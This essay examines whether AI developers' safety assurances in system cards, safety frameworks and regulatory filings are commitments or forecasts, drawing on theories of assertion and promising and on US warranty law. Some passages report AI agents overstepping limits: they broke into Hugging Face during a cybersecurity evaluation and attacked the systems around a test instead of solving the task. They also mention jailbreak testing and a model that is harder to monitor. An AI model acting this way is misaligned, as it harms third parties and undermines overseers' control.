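# AI Developers' Safety Assurances as Commitments Rather Than Predictions

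## What a safety assurance is and how it differs from a forecast

A safety assurance is a statement in which a developer invites others to rely on a system, or on its own conduct, being safe in a specified way. Companies that build large AI models give these assurances to customers at launch, to the public in technical reports, and increasingly to governments. Many concern severe harm, such as the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computer systems.

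The two most important kinds of document are system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's test results and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's public policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. AI companies began to publish frameworks in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025, including Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

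Engineers use the word "assurance" a little differently from everyday speech. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk. Assurance in this sense is a state of the evidence. Engineers set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each claim in a safety case is a true-or-false statement, such as that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Safety cases for AI are still partly a hope. As late as September 2026, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Even an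 excellent safety case might never be shared with anyone, whereas an assurance in the everyday sense begins when somebody tells another person that they can count on the result.

### One sentence, two readings

Suppose an AI developer says, "This model will not give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon." After months of testing, its staff estimate a 98% chance that this will hold true for as long as the model is on sale.

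On one reading, the sentence is shorthand for that number. It is then a forecast, a statement of how likely an event is, and people judge it by its accuracy. If somebody does get meaningful help, that doesn't refute the forecast, because things with a 2% chance do happen. A developer that made the same forecast about fifty models, with independent risks, should expect one failure on average and would have about a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A single failure is still some evidence against the developer's forecast, since it shifts the odds by a factor of ten towards a rival who gave failure a 20% chance. But telling good forecasters from bad ones takes a long record and a test of calibration, the match between stated confidence and results.

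On the other reading, the developer is telling people that they may act on the sentence. A university might then drop its own filter on biology questions, or a regulator might put off an inspection. Both would be relying on the developer, which means acting, or giving up an alternative, because of what they were told. If the model then helps someone build a weapon, "2% events happen" is a poor reply to the university, because it gave up a precaution on the developer's word. The university can reasonably ask what the developer now owes, even if the answer might turn out to be "nothing". It would be strange to ask a forecaster the same question.

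A safety assurance and a forecast are different speech acts, which are things a person does by saying something, such as asserting, promising, warranting or certifying. An onlooker and the engineer in charge can both tell the driver of a loaded truck, "The bridge will hold." Even if they have looked at the same drawings and are equally confident, the engineer has done something the onlooker has not. Theories of assertion and promising differ over exactly what that is.

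What the statement is about also matters. The invented sentence is about a future event that depends partly on strangers trying to misuse the model. "This model cannot give meaningful help" would be about the system's present state, and would already be true or false when the developer published it. "We will not release a model that gives meaningful help" would be about the developer's own future conduct, the only one of the three that is more or less within the developer's control.

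### What developers actually say

Real statements are rarely as blunt as the invented one, though advertising comes close. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use". This claim describes the system's present state, without a number or qualification. Anthropic is much more careful later in the post. It says that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests), that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and that preventing such jailbreaks completely is "likely impossible". The launch claim reads as an assurance, but these details support a probability, perhaps a high one, that the model is safe.

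Other launch claims are comparisons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it keeps more reliably to what its operators intend and permit. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This claim is also about the present, but one model can be better aligned than another even if both are unsafe. The overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

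The conclusions in system cards are more guarded than the invented sentence. The closest real example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treats the model as though it can. It relies on protections around the model, such as classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests), access controls and a rapid response to jailbreaks, and believes that these make catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". Anthropic is therefore estimating the likelihood of a future event based on its current safeguards, which is a much weaker claim than saying the event will not happen.

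Anthropic words its other risk conclusions in much the same way. Its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the overall risk from its models, calls severe and pervasive misalignment that its tests have missed "very unlikely". Anthropic revises such judgements as a forecaster would. In July 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 recorded that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. By September, Anthropic had moved its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

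OpenAI's conclusion about Astra is harder to classify as either an assurance or a forecast. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes that it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. "We believe" sounds like a forecast, but the rest of the phrase echoes a pledge in the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, not to deploy models above its "High" capability threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". By saying that this condition is met, OpenAI is also saying that it has kept its pledge.

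Like most commitments in safety frameworks, that pledge concerns the developer's own future conduct. These commitments vary a lot in firmness. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Meta's statement that it "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, and xAI's outline of procedures that it "may utilize". Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

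Contract terms apply to fewer people. In the Fable 5 launch post, Anthropic came close to offering one when it told business customers that it would retain their traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, would not train new Claude models on it, and would then delete it in almost all cases. This is again a precise statement about future conduct, but it becomes a contract term only if the customer's agreement includes it. The promise is also about data, and does not cover what Anthropic would owe if the model itself did harm.

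Lastly, developers make statements to regulators. A developer that signs the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits, among other things, to define measurable tiers for each large-scale risk it identifies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with both regimes. It is an explanation of compliance rather than a signed declaration, but like a signature on the Code, it mainly concerns what the developer does and will do. OpenAI warns in the document that its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a company can use the same words in two documents and commit itself to different things.

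### Five questions

Sorting statements by type goes only so far, since a line of advertising can bind a company more tightly than a formal pledge full of "may". Five questions bring out what an assurance amounts to:

1. What exactly did the developer say?
2. Who may rely on it?
3. What is the standard of answerability?
4. What does the developer owe if the statement fails?
5. How can the developer withdraw it?

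The exact content of an assurance is less clear than it seems. In the invented sentence, "meaningful help" doesn't specify who is being helped or what the help is compared with. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers help to novices beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. A model that saved a trained virologist six months of work on a known pathogen might not cross that threshold, but most newspaper readers would call that meaningful help. "This model" is also ambiguous. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the sentence could be true of one and false of the other.

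Safeguards also change after launch. Fable 5 at first handed most biology and chemistry questions to an older model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had said at launch that it hoped to narrow the blocks, so the change was foreseeable. But "safe for general use" fits the strict and loose versions equally well, which suggests that the phrase specifies very little. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of a later Anthropic system card, makes a similar complaint about risk thresholds. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's higher biology threshold, but asks what test result would have crossed it. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell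 when such a conclusion has stopped being true.

Those who may rely on a safety assurance include paying customers, firms that build products on the model, regulators and the general public. Developers can limit who may rely on an assurance or what readers should infer from it. For example, OpenAI set decoy targets to see whether its models would attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none, but OpenAI adds that these figures describe test conditions without cyber safeguards, not normal use. The victims of an attack with biological weapons are an awkward case, since most will never have read a system card or given anything up because of one. It is much less clear whether they can hold the developer to its words than whether a customer can.

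The standard of answerability determines whether the speaker must answer for the claim's truth, for reasonable care in making it, or only for honest belief in it. Suppose the invented sentence proves false after thorough and honest testing. A developer that answers for truth has failed to meet its standard. One that answers for care can point to its tests, and one that answers only for honesty just has to show that it believed what it said. Phrases like "we believe" tend to suggest the weakest standard, though a reader may fairly assume that a company with privileged access to the model has some basis for its beliefs.

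A developer that fails to keep a safety assurance might owe money, a repair, the withdrawal of the model or a public explanation, or it might owe nothing and suffer only damage to its reputation. In 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to harden its infrastructure. Whether OpenAI owed anyone that pause, or owed Hugging Face something else, depends partly on what it had said beforehand and to whom.

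The difference between an assurance and a forecast is clearest when one is withdrawn. A forecaster who learns something new should change the forecast, but people may already have acted on an assurance before it is changed. All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared a critical threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient "under our Preparedness Framework". A rewrite can make the rules stricter, but anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to that judgement needs to know which version it meant.

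### Why an assurance needs a forecast and adds to it

The two readings are compatible. A developer deciding whether to give the bioweapon assurance needs to estimate the chance, *p*, that it will fail. The developer gains *G* by giving the assurance (perhaps customers or permission to release) and loses *L* if it fails, including whatever it would then owe. In purely selfish terms, the assurance is worth giving if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. If *p* is 2%, the loss has to be less than fifty times the gain.

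The forecast supplies *p* but not the developer's share of the loss, which depends on what the developer has undertaken and on the law. Harm to other people counts toward *L* only to the extent that the developer will be held responsible for it, so a company that expects to owe nothing and cares little for its reputation has little to lose by giving the assurance at almost any *p*.

A developer can also act on a probability without giving an assurance. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treated the model as High capability and switched on the corresponding safeguards, instead of using the lack of evidence to reassure the public.

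If the staff privately think that the invented sentence has only a 60% chance of holding, and the company publishes it without qualification, the company has still invited people to rely on it. Their low confidence makes the assurance reckless or dishonest but doesn't cancel it. Suppose an independent forecaster studies the same test results as an honest developer, arrives at the same 98%, and publishes the figure. A customer learns as much about the model from the forecaster as from the developer. But only the developer has told the customer to go ahead and use it, and the customer will call the developer if the sentence turns out to be false.

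## What a speaker takes on by giving an assurance

Suppose a developer tells a hospital, "This model is safe to deploy." The hospital starts using the model to draft discharge letters and, relying on this assurance, stops having a second nurse check the doses. A few weeks later the model gets a dose wrong and a patient falls ill. The hospital seems to have a complaint against the developer, but philosophers disagree about what kind, and the answer affects what the hospital can ask for. The developer may have staked its reputation on the model's safety and lost, failed to back up a claim, or broken something like a promise.

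### Giving one's word

In *Other Minds*, J. L. Austin (1946) compared saying "I know" with saying "I promise". Someone who says "I'm sure" speaks only for themselves. Hearers are free to accept it or not, and if they act on it, that is largely their own responsibility. Austin thought that when I say "I know", "I give others my word". This is different in kind from reporting greater confidence, since no degree of confidence is higher than being quite sure. A hearer who is given this assurance may act on the claim and even say "I know" to others. A speaker who says "I know" lightly may be to blame if the hearer gets into trouble by relying on it.

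Austin held that people can say "I know" even though human beings are fallible, but not when they have a concrete reason to think they may be mistaken in this particular case. A hearer can ask whether the speaker is in a position to know, and the answer will be about the present and the past, not the future. So the developer could point to its tests and say "We know this model is safe to deploy" even though all software sometimes fails, but not if last week's tests had turned up a dosing error that nobody could explain.

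The usual objection to the comparison is that saying "I promise" makes a promise, whereas saying "I know" doesn't make knowledge. If I promise to come and don't, I still promised, but if I say I know something and it turns out to be false, I never knew it. Vaccarino Bremner (2020), in *‘When you (say you) know, you can’t be wrong’*, describes nearly sixty years of derision on this point, including Geach calling Austin's treatment "valueless".

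Austin had anticipated the objection, and replied that in both cases the speaker is faulted for what they said, namely that they promised or that they knew. Vaccarino Bremner defends him along similar lines, arguing that he never took saying "I know" to be an act of knowing. In one of her examples, Odile bought milk yesterday and tells Hugo she knows there is some in the fridge, but he has already drunk it. Odile didn't know, yet she had every right to say that she did, and she had still given Hugo her word. De Lara goes further and calls the standard reading of the analogy a strawman.

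The defence works well enough for safety assurances. When the hospital finds out that the developer didn't know the model was safe, its complaint still stands, because the complaint is that the developer didn't know. But Austin is vague about what follows. He says that others may "round on" the speaker, which means that the hospital may be angry, but not much else.

### Penalties and reasons

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was more definite. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, by Shapiro, explains that Peirce's model was the affidavit. A person who swears one before a notary faces a penalty if it is untrue, unless they have a sufficient excuse. Peirce thought that every assertion works like this on a smaller scale, and that a speaker whose assertion is untrue usually loses some of their reputation for truthfulness. Shapiro points out that a real guarantee goes further, because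 it commits the guarantor to make good the loss. On Peirce's account, the hospital may trust the developer less and tell other hospitals why, but the developer need not pay for the patient's treatment.

Robert Brandom's account of assertion starts from the practice of giving and asking for reasons. In his view, speakers who assert something take on a duty to justify the claim if someone challenges it, and they allow others to repeat the claim and refer challengers back to them. Both effects last until the speaker withdraws the claim. Suppose the hospital's insurer asks why the second nurse has gone. The hospital can answer that the developer said the model was safe, and the developer must then produce evidence, show that the challenge is unfounded, or withdraw the claim.

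Shapiro prefers Brandom's account because accepting a penalty doesn't seem to create a duty to give reasons, which people who assert things normally have. A detective who says, "I'll eat my hat if Smith isn't guilty," can answer a colleague's request for evidence with "Just wait and you'll see" and still have to eat the hat if wrong. Brandom's account can explain Peirce's penalty, since a speaker who has a duty to answer challenges and keeps failing to will lose credibility.

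A developer that answered every request for test results with "If it goes wrong, blame us" would satisfy Peirce. But no one can blame the developer until the patient is ill, whereas the hospital can ask for reasons before it drops the nurse. If Brandom is right, the developer should have something like a safety case ready when it makes the claim.

Developers often have evidence that they can't publish, for instance because it would help people attack the model. Brandom allows for "bare assertions", claims that the speaker declines to defend. Shapiro discusses an employee who tells a colleague, "Sorry, I won't say more, but there is a downsizing coming". On this view the employee has still made an assertion and still has a duty to justify it, despite refusing to. People can still rely on each other's assertions if a few speakers refuse, but if everyone did, nobody's word would be worth citing.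 A developer that withholds its biology results is in the employee's position. Showing the evidence to a regulator in private seems better than asking everyone for trust.

Brandom is too strict about what counts as a challenge. He requires the challenger to assert something incompatible with the claim and to be equally entitled to assert it. That might be fair between two scientists with similar laboratories. But the hospital has no access to the developer's training data or internal tests, so it can rarely say with authority that the model is unsafe. It can only ask, "How do you know?" *The definition of assertion* (Marsili, 2024) counts such questions as challenges, and this account suits AI much better.

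Marsili also combines Peirce's idea with Brandom's. Someone who asserts a claim is open to criticism if it is false and must be ready to show that it is true. A speaker can have one of these responsibilities without the other. A man who guesses at dinner that two absent colleagues are having an affair can deserve blame for the slur, but he can answer "How do you know?" by saying he was only guessing. A debater who agrees to defend eating children must answer challenges, but it would be silly to blame them for saying something false.

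To assert a claim, a speaker must present it as true as well as accept both duties. In Marsili's example, someone who says "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed" accepts the consequences without actually saying that Socrates never existed. Similarly, a developer that says "We take full responsibility for the safety of this model" has not told the hospital that the model is safe, since the sentence would be at least as appropriate for a dangerous model.

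A developer might test carefully and still, through bad luck, give a false assurance. Marsili imagines Bodo, a medieval man who says that the Sun goes round the Earth because the best astronomers of his day think so. Nobody should blame Bodo, but he needs an excuse only because he was answerable for the truth of what he said. On this view, speakers are answerable for whether their claims are true, and having taken care can excuse them if the claims are false. The developer would therefore have to explain why it should be excused, without the hospital having to prove that the developer was careless.

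Ball, in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, rejects Brandom's account altogether. One objection is that speakers can be entitled to a claim even when they have no further reasons to give for it. If I say that I can see a goldfinch in the yard, for example, I may have nothing to add in support. This objection matters less for safety assurances, since nobody can see at a glance that a model is safe, and a developer should always have further support to offer. Ball concludes that asserting a claim creates an obligation to ensure that it is true, which a speaker meets by knowing it. That standard would be very demanding, because good evidence that falls short of knowledge would not be enough, and few developers could honestly claim to know that a frontier model is safe.

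### Promising an event

The discussion so far treats "safe to deploy" as a claim about the present. The hospital probably also hears a claim about the future, that the model won't harm its patients. In *Lecture VIII* of *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, defined a promise as "an accepted assurance" that some event or state of things will come about. The speaker need not control the event. In law, a person can promise that it will rain tomorrow, because the promise puts the risk of dry weather on them. If it doesn't rain, they pay damages, just as they would for failing to deliver a bale of cotton they had promised.

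If Holmes is right, the developer can promise that the model won't harm patients even though the outcome depends partly on nurses, software updates and luck. But Holmes doesn't hold promisors liable for every loss that follows from a broken promise. In his example, a carrier that fails to deliver sawmill machinery from Liverpool to Vancouver Island probably wouldn't owe the cost of hiring substitutes during the delay, even if it knew that replacements had to come from England, unless it had fairly accepted that extra risk. The price helps show what the parties intended, since ordinary commercial prices rarely cover exceptional risks. A developer that charges a few cents per letter has probably not agreed to pay for a patient's lifelong care.

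One criticism is that nobody can carry out a promise of rain. Austin thought that a promisor must be in a position to do what they promise, just as someone who claims to know something must be in a position to know it. Ball similarly holds that promising creates an obligation to ensure the outcome through one's own actions. *Promising by Right* holds that the right to promise belongs to people with the foresight and self-control to make only promises they can keep. Companies whose models keep surprising them would struggle to meet that requirement. Holmes partly concedes the point, allowing that moral obligation may extend only to what is within the promisor's power, and defends his definition only for law.

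Another criticism is that Holmes turns promises into insurance, because he says that the promisor is free to break the contract as long as they pay damages. Kelley (2000), in *A Critical Analysis of Holmes's Theory of Contract*, traces this focus on consequences to the positivism of Mill and Comte, who wanted to explain events by their regular relations to other events and not by hidden essences. But a hospital that wanted a safe model might not be satisfied with damages. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, stresses that speakers owe the duties created by assertions and promises to particular people, who can call them to account in a way that strangers can't. The hospital might want an apology, an explanation or a fix.

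Nobody controls the rain, so insurance is the most that anyone could sensibly want from an assurance about it. An AI developer can't control every user, but it does control the training, the tests and the safeguards. Holmes gives a good account of how the developer could take on the remaining risk, but the hospital can also expect it to take steps to make the system safe.

In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) treats both assertions and promises as ways of giving one's word. The speaker invites the hearer to rely on a statement being true, and a hearer who accepts gains a claim against the speaker. A promise is the case where the statement is about what the speaker will do. So whether the developer invited the hospital to rely on its statement matters more than whether it said "is safe" or "will be safe".

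Thomson's Aggravation Principle holds that a claim is more stringent the worse things will be for the person if the other party fails to honour it. Losing a job or a lot of money counts, but distress caused only by what the person believes does not. So a developer that gives the same assurance to a hospital and to a student who wants help with limericks has much more reason to make sure it is true for the hospital.

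### Expectations created on purpose

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), derives the duty to keep promises from a more general duty about the expectations we create in other people. His Principle F appears, alongside weaker principles, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*. Applied to a developer that tells the hospital it will keep a filter for dangerous doses switched on, the conditions are:

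1. The developer freely and deliberately leads the hospital to expect that the filter will stay on unless the hospital agrees otherwise.
2. It knows that the hospital wants to be sure of this.
3. It is trying to give the hospital that certainty, and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
4. The hospital knows that the developer has these beliefs and aims.
5. The developer wants the hospital to know this, and knows that it does.
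6. The hospital is aware of that too.

If all six hold, the developer must keep the filter on unless it has some special justification or the hospital consents to the change.

Principle F is about what the speaker will do, so it applies to the conduct that "This model is safe to deploy" suggests, such as keeping the safeguards in place, and not directly to the statement itself. It is doubtful that the statement suggests enough to meet all six conditions, particularly if the developer published it for everyone and has never heard of the hospital.

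Scanlon's weaker duties cover more cases, and none of them requires a promise. Under the duty of due care, if people are likely to suffer a significant loss by relying on you, you must take care not to give them reasonable but false expectations about what you will do. If you have created such an expectation, deliberately or carelessly, another duty requires you to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning is often enough. Principle M prohibits manipulation. Roughly, you may not get someone to act by leading them to expect something in return that you don't intend to give, when you can foresee that they will lose significantly by it. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010) sets out the principle in full.

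Critics say Scanlon's account of promising is circular. On that account, a hospital expects a developer to keep its word because the developer has a duty to, but it has that duty only because the hospital expects it to. Thomsen, in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, revises the theory to explain how a promise can give assurance. The problem seems less serious for companies than for friends, since customers often have other reasons to expect a company to keep its word, such as its contracts, its reputation and the risk of a lawsuit.

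### Taking an assurance back

A speaker can retract an assertion without anyone's permission. According to Ball, a retraction ends the speaker's commitment from that moment on, but it remains true that they were committed before. If the developer retracts its assurance on Monday, the hospital can bring back the nurse on Tuesday, but it still has grounds to complain about the patient who fell ill on Sunday.

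Pruss (2010) treats assertion as a kind of promise and retraction as a form of apology. Such an apology expresses regret and tells the other person, who may have relied on the claim, that it didn't hold. By that standard, quietly editing a web page is a very poor retraction. Retracting a claim also counts against the speaker, or should. Shapiro notes that people who make claims lightly and withdraw them whenever someone objects may find that others stop taking their word.

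Under Principle F, only the hospital can release the developer from its promise to keep the filter on. A month's warning might satisfy the weaker duty to prevent loss, because the hospital would have time to make other arrangements, but it wouldn't cancel the promise. So when a developer changes its mind, as Anthropic did when it dropped one of its safety pledges, what it owes depends largely on whether it had made a promise or only described its plans, which is hard to tell when both are called "policies".

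### What hedges change

The developer could have hedged by saying "We believe it is safe" or "We are 95% confident it is safe." Either hedge would change what the developer has to answer for, though some duties would remain.

"It is safe" is false if the model is unsafe, but "We believe it is safe" is, taken literally, false only if the developer doesn't believe it. The developer is then speaking for its own part, as Austin would say, and the hospital decides how much weight to give its opinion. In Marsili's discussion of guesses, you can always ask someone who is guessing "What makes you think that?", but they can dismiss "Do you really know that?" A developer should have better grounds than a guesser, so "we believe" seems to lower the standard from truth to something like honesty plus a reasonable basis. Courts have their own rules about how much basis an opinion implies.

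"We are 95% confident" also describes the developer's state of mind, but it is more useful than "We believe". Suppose that dropping the nurse saves the hospital *S*, and that an unsafe model would cost it *D*. If the hospital trusts the figure, dropping the nurse makes financial sense when *S* is greater than 0.05 × *D*. "We believe" could mean 95% confidence, but it could also mean 60%, which would raise the threshold eightfold to 0.4 × *D*. People can also use the stated figures to check the developer's calibration over many such claims.

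When developers state their confidence as a number, the doubt also stays visible as people pass the claim on. Suppose the hospital's system needs three models from three developers, each of whom is 95% confident that its own is safe. If the risks are independent, the hospital should be only about 86% confident that the whole system is safe (0.95³). If all three had said only "It is safe", the hospital might have repeated those words to its patients without mentioning any doubt.

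For Austin, whether a developer with a 5% doubt can say "We know" depends on where the doubt comes from. If it comes from general humility about software, the developer can still say it. If the developer has in mind a particular error that it can't explain, it has a concrete reason to think it may be wrong and should keep the hedge, even if the chance is small.

Developers can put the uncertainty inside the claim instead of hedging it. A developer that says "The risk is low" without a hedge must be ready to defend the claim, but one injured patient doesn't refute it. When Anthropic writes that it *believes* the catastrophic risk is low, it both hedges the claim and puts uncertainty inside it.

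"Safe to deploy" probably already contains some uncertainty. It must mean something like "risky to an acceptable degree", since nobody thinks it means "will never harm anyone", and people differ over what is acceptable. Shapiro's suggestion about taste might apply here. Someone who says that sea cucumbers are tasty may be giving their word only to people with similar tastes. If "safe" works the same way, the developer's claim is of no use to a hospital that is more cautious than the developer. The developer would do much better to state the level of risk it considers acceptable.

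A speaker might also say, in effect, "It is safe, but I wouldn't put any stock in that if I were you." Shapiro thinks this speaker may still have endorsed the claim while giving hearers a reason not to rely on it. The speaker can be criticized if the claim is wrong, but someone who relied on it despite the warning has a weaker complaint.

### When the speaker is a company

These theories are mostly about individual people, and a company doesn't obviously have beliefs. The chief executive may sincerely think the model is safe while half of the test team has doubts. If an assertion expresses a belief, it is unclear whose belief the developer has expressed.

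Peirce's and Brandom's accounts help here because they don't depend on a single mind behind the words. A company can lose its reputation, and can produce evidence when asked, even after everyone who worked on the original claim has left. Vaccarino Bremner distinguishes the authority that all speakers of a language grant each other from the authority a community gives judges, committees and newspapers in their official roles. A developer's safety claims seem closer to the official kind. An engineer's remark at a party doesn't commit the company, even if the engineer knows more about the model than whoever approved the system card.

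Someone with the authority to speak for the company has to make the claim, though; a good press office is not enough. Shapiro imagines a spokesperson who signs a contract to defend a client against a rumour, whatever challenges come up. The spokesperson has agreed to argue that the rumour is false but has not thereby asserted that it is, and nobody could cite the contract as evidence.

The standard of honest belief is still hard to apply to companies, because a company could meet it by keeping bad news from its executives. Austin's question, whether the speaker was in a position to know, is a better test. If the dosing error was in the test team's files, the developer was in a position to know about it, even if the chief executive never saw them.

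If the hospital asks the model itself whether it is safe and the model says yes, it is less clear who has made a commitment. Many philosophers would hold the company that owns a chatbot responsible for what it says. Löhr argues that this doesn't fully work, because users can't make sense of the conversation without treating the chatbot as the one making the commitments. The developer's own published claims don't raise this problem, so a cautious hospital would ask for a published claim.

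### People who never accepted the assurance

The patient who fell ill had never heard of the developer, so on most accounts of promising, the developer promised the patient nothing. Holmes requires acceptance, and notes that someone who does what an advertisement asks without having seen it can't claim the reward. Thomson requires the hearer to take up the speaker's invitation, and Scanlon's Principle F requires each side to know a good deal about what the other is thinking.

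Under theories of assertion, a speaker answers to more people. In the version of Brandom's account that Shapiro defends, the "hearer" is anyone who learns of the claim, whether or not the speaker addressed them. A journalist who comes across "This model is safe to deploy" can ask the developer for its reasons, just as the hospital can. This still excludes the patient, who didn't learn of the claim.

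One reply is that the patient relied on the developer indirectly. The hospital accepted the developer's word and used it to decide how to treat patients, who trusted the hospital. Austin's point that hearers can pass on a speaker's word helps explain this chain, though the patient's most direct complaint would be against the hospital. Another reply is that the patient doesn't need the assurance. Thomson holds that people have claims against others not to cause them harm, and these claims don't depend on having read a system card. I find this reply more convincing. The patient's complaint is about the injury, while the hospital can also complain about the developer's word.

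Many members of the public distrust AI companies and may not believe the assurance when they hear it. If the duty depends on creating an expectation, a developer might owe people less the less they trust it, which seems backwards. Liberman (2020) argues that expectation theories, like their main rivals, explain typical promises but not every case in which we have to keep our word. Austin handles sceptics better because, on his account, a promise gives you the right to rely on it even if you decide not to. A regulator that never believed a developer's assurance can therefore still hold the developer to it.

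## Warranty: answering for a claim that turns out false

Philosophers disagree about what a speaker owes when an honest and careful assurance turns out to be false, but the law of sales is fairly definite. An express warranty is a seller's statement about a product that becomes part of the sale. If the statement is false, the seller is liable, even if it believed the statement and took every reasonable care. The seller bears the risk of being wrong, much as Holmes's promisor, who promises rain, bears the risk that the weather stays dry.

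The main US rule is section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose sales provisions nearly every state has adopted. California's version matters most for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law in their standard terms for customers outside Europe.

### From statement to warranty

The New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* gives the standard wording. A seller creates a warranty by stating a fact or making a promise to the buyer that is about the goods and becomes part of "the basis of the bargain". The goods must then match what the seller said. Descriptions and samples can create a warranty in the same way.

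A seller can give a warranty without using the word "warrant" or "guarantee", or even meaning to give one. But under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*, mere opinion or praise of the goods creates no warranty. Lawyers call praise puffery when it is too vague for a buyer to rely on. "Our most trustworthy model yet" is probably puffery, but "The model refuses every request for a dose above the legal limit" is not, because a tester could prove it false.

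The "basis of the bargain" is harder to pin down. Buyers used to have to prove that they had relied on the seller's statement. They no longer do, according to the code's official comments, which appear in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*. Whatever the seller affirms about the goods during bargaining is part of the agreement unless there is clear proof otherwise. Lawyers still disagree about whether the seller can prove this by showing that the buyer ignored the statement, or must show that it took the statement back before the sale. A buyer who never came across the statement is in a weak position on either view. A Hawaii court held that advertisements were not part of a bargain when there was no evidence that the buyer had read them or knew about them. Most of a developer's customers have never opened a system card, so they would be in a weak position to claim that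 its statements were part of their bargain.

According to the comments, technical specifications can describe goods more exactly than ordinary language. A system card with measured refusal rates looks a lot like a specification, if the buyer can show that it was part of the deal. Under the comments, an assurance that the seller gives after the sale can also modify the contract, even if the buyer pays nothing extra. This could happen often with AI, because developers keep updating their models and publishing new claims about them long after customers sign up.

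OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample* summarizes *Autzen v. Taylor Lumber Sales* (1977) as holding that a seller who brings a third party's statement into the bargaining can make it the seller's own warranty. A developer that quotes outside testers in its sales pitch may therefore have to answer for their findings.

### A completely safe golf ball

The leading Californian example is *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), in which the Supreme Court of California considered the Golfing Gizmo, a practice device for unskilled golfers. Its golf ball was attached to cords that were supposed to bring it back after each shot. The label included an instruction to "drive the ball with full power" and the assurance "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player."

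Louise Hauter bought a Gizmo from a catalogue in 1966 as a Christmas present for her thirteen-year-old son, Fred. The following July, after using it about a dozen times, he set it up in the front yard according to the instructions and took his normal swing with a seven-iron. The ball hit him on the head and left him with brain damage. A safety engineer testified that Fred had hit underneath the ball and caught the cord with his club, swinging the ball into his temple. A professional golfer deliberately hit some low shots and found that the cord tangled in the same way.

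The manufacturer and the catalogue company didn't dispute any of this, but the jury still found for them unanimously. The trial judge overruled the jury, and the Supreme Court agreed that no reasonable view of the evidence could support the verdict.

One possible defence was puffery. The court did find some in the catalogue, which told buyers that after a few hours "you'll be challenging Jack Nicklaus". Earlier courts had also excused sellers who called a jukebox a "good machine" or said a mobile home would "last a lifetime". But "completely safe" described an important characteristic of the product, and courts had treated similar claims about vaporizers, cosmetics and tyres as factual. The sweeping wording didn't help the sellers either, because courts tend to read an unqualified statement in favour of the injured consumer.

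The sellers also argued that golf is dangerous and that nobody could expect the Gizmo to be safe unless the player hit the ball squarely. The court replied that the sellers had designed it for "duffers", who rarely hit the ball squarely. An assurance that covered only good shots would hardly ever protect buyers. The sellers' private intent was irrelevant because the question was what a consumer could reasonably believe.

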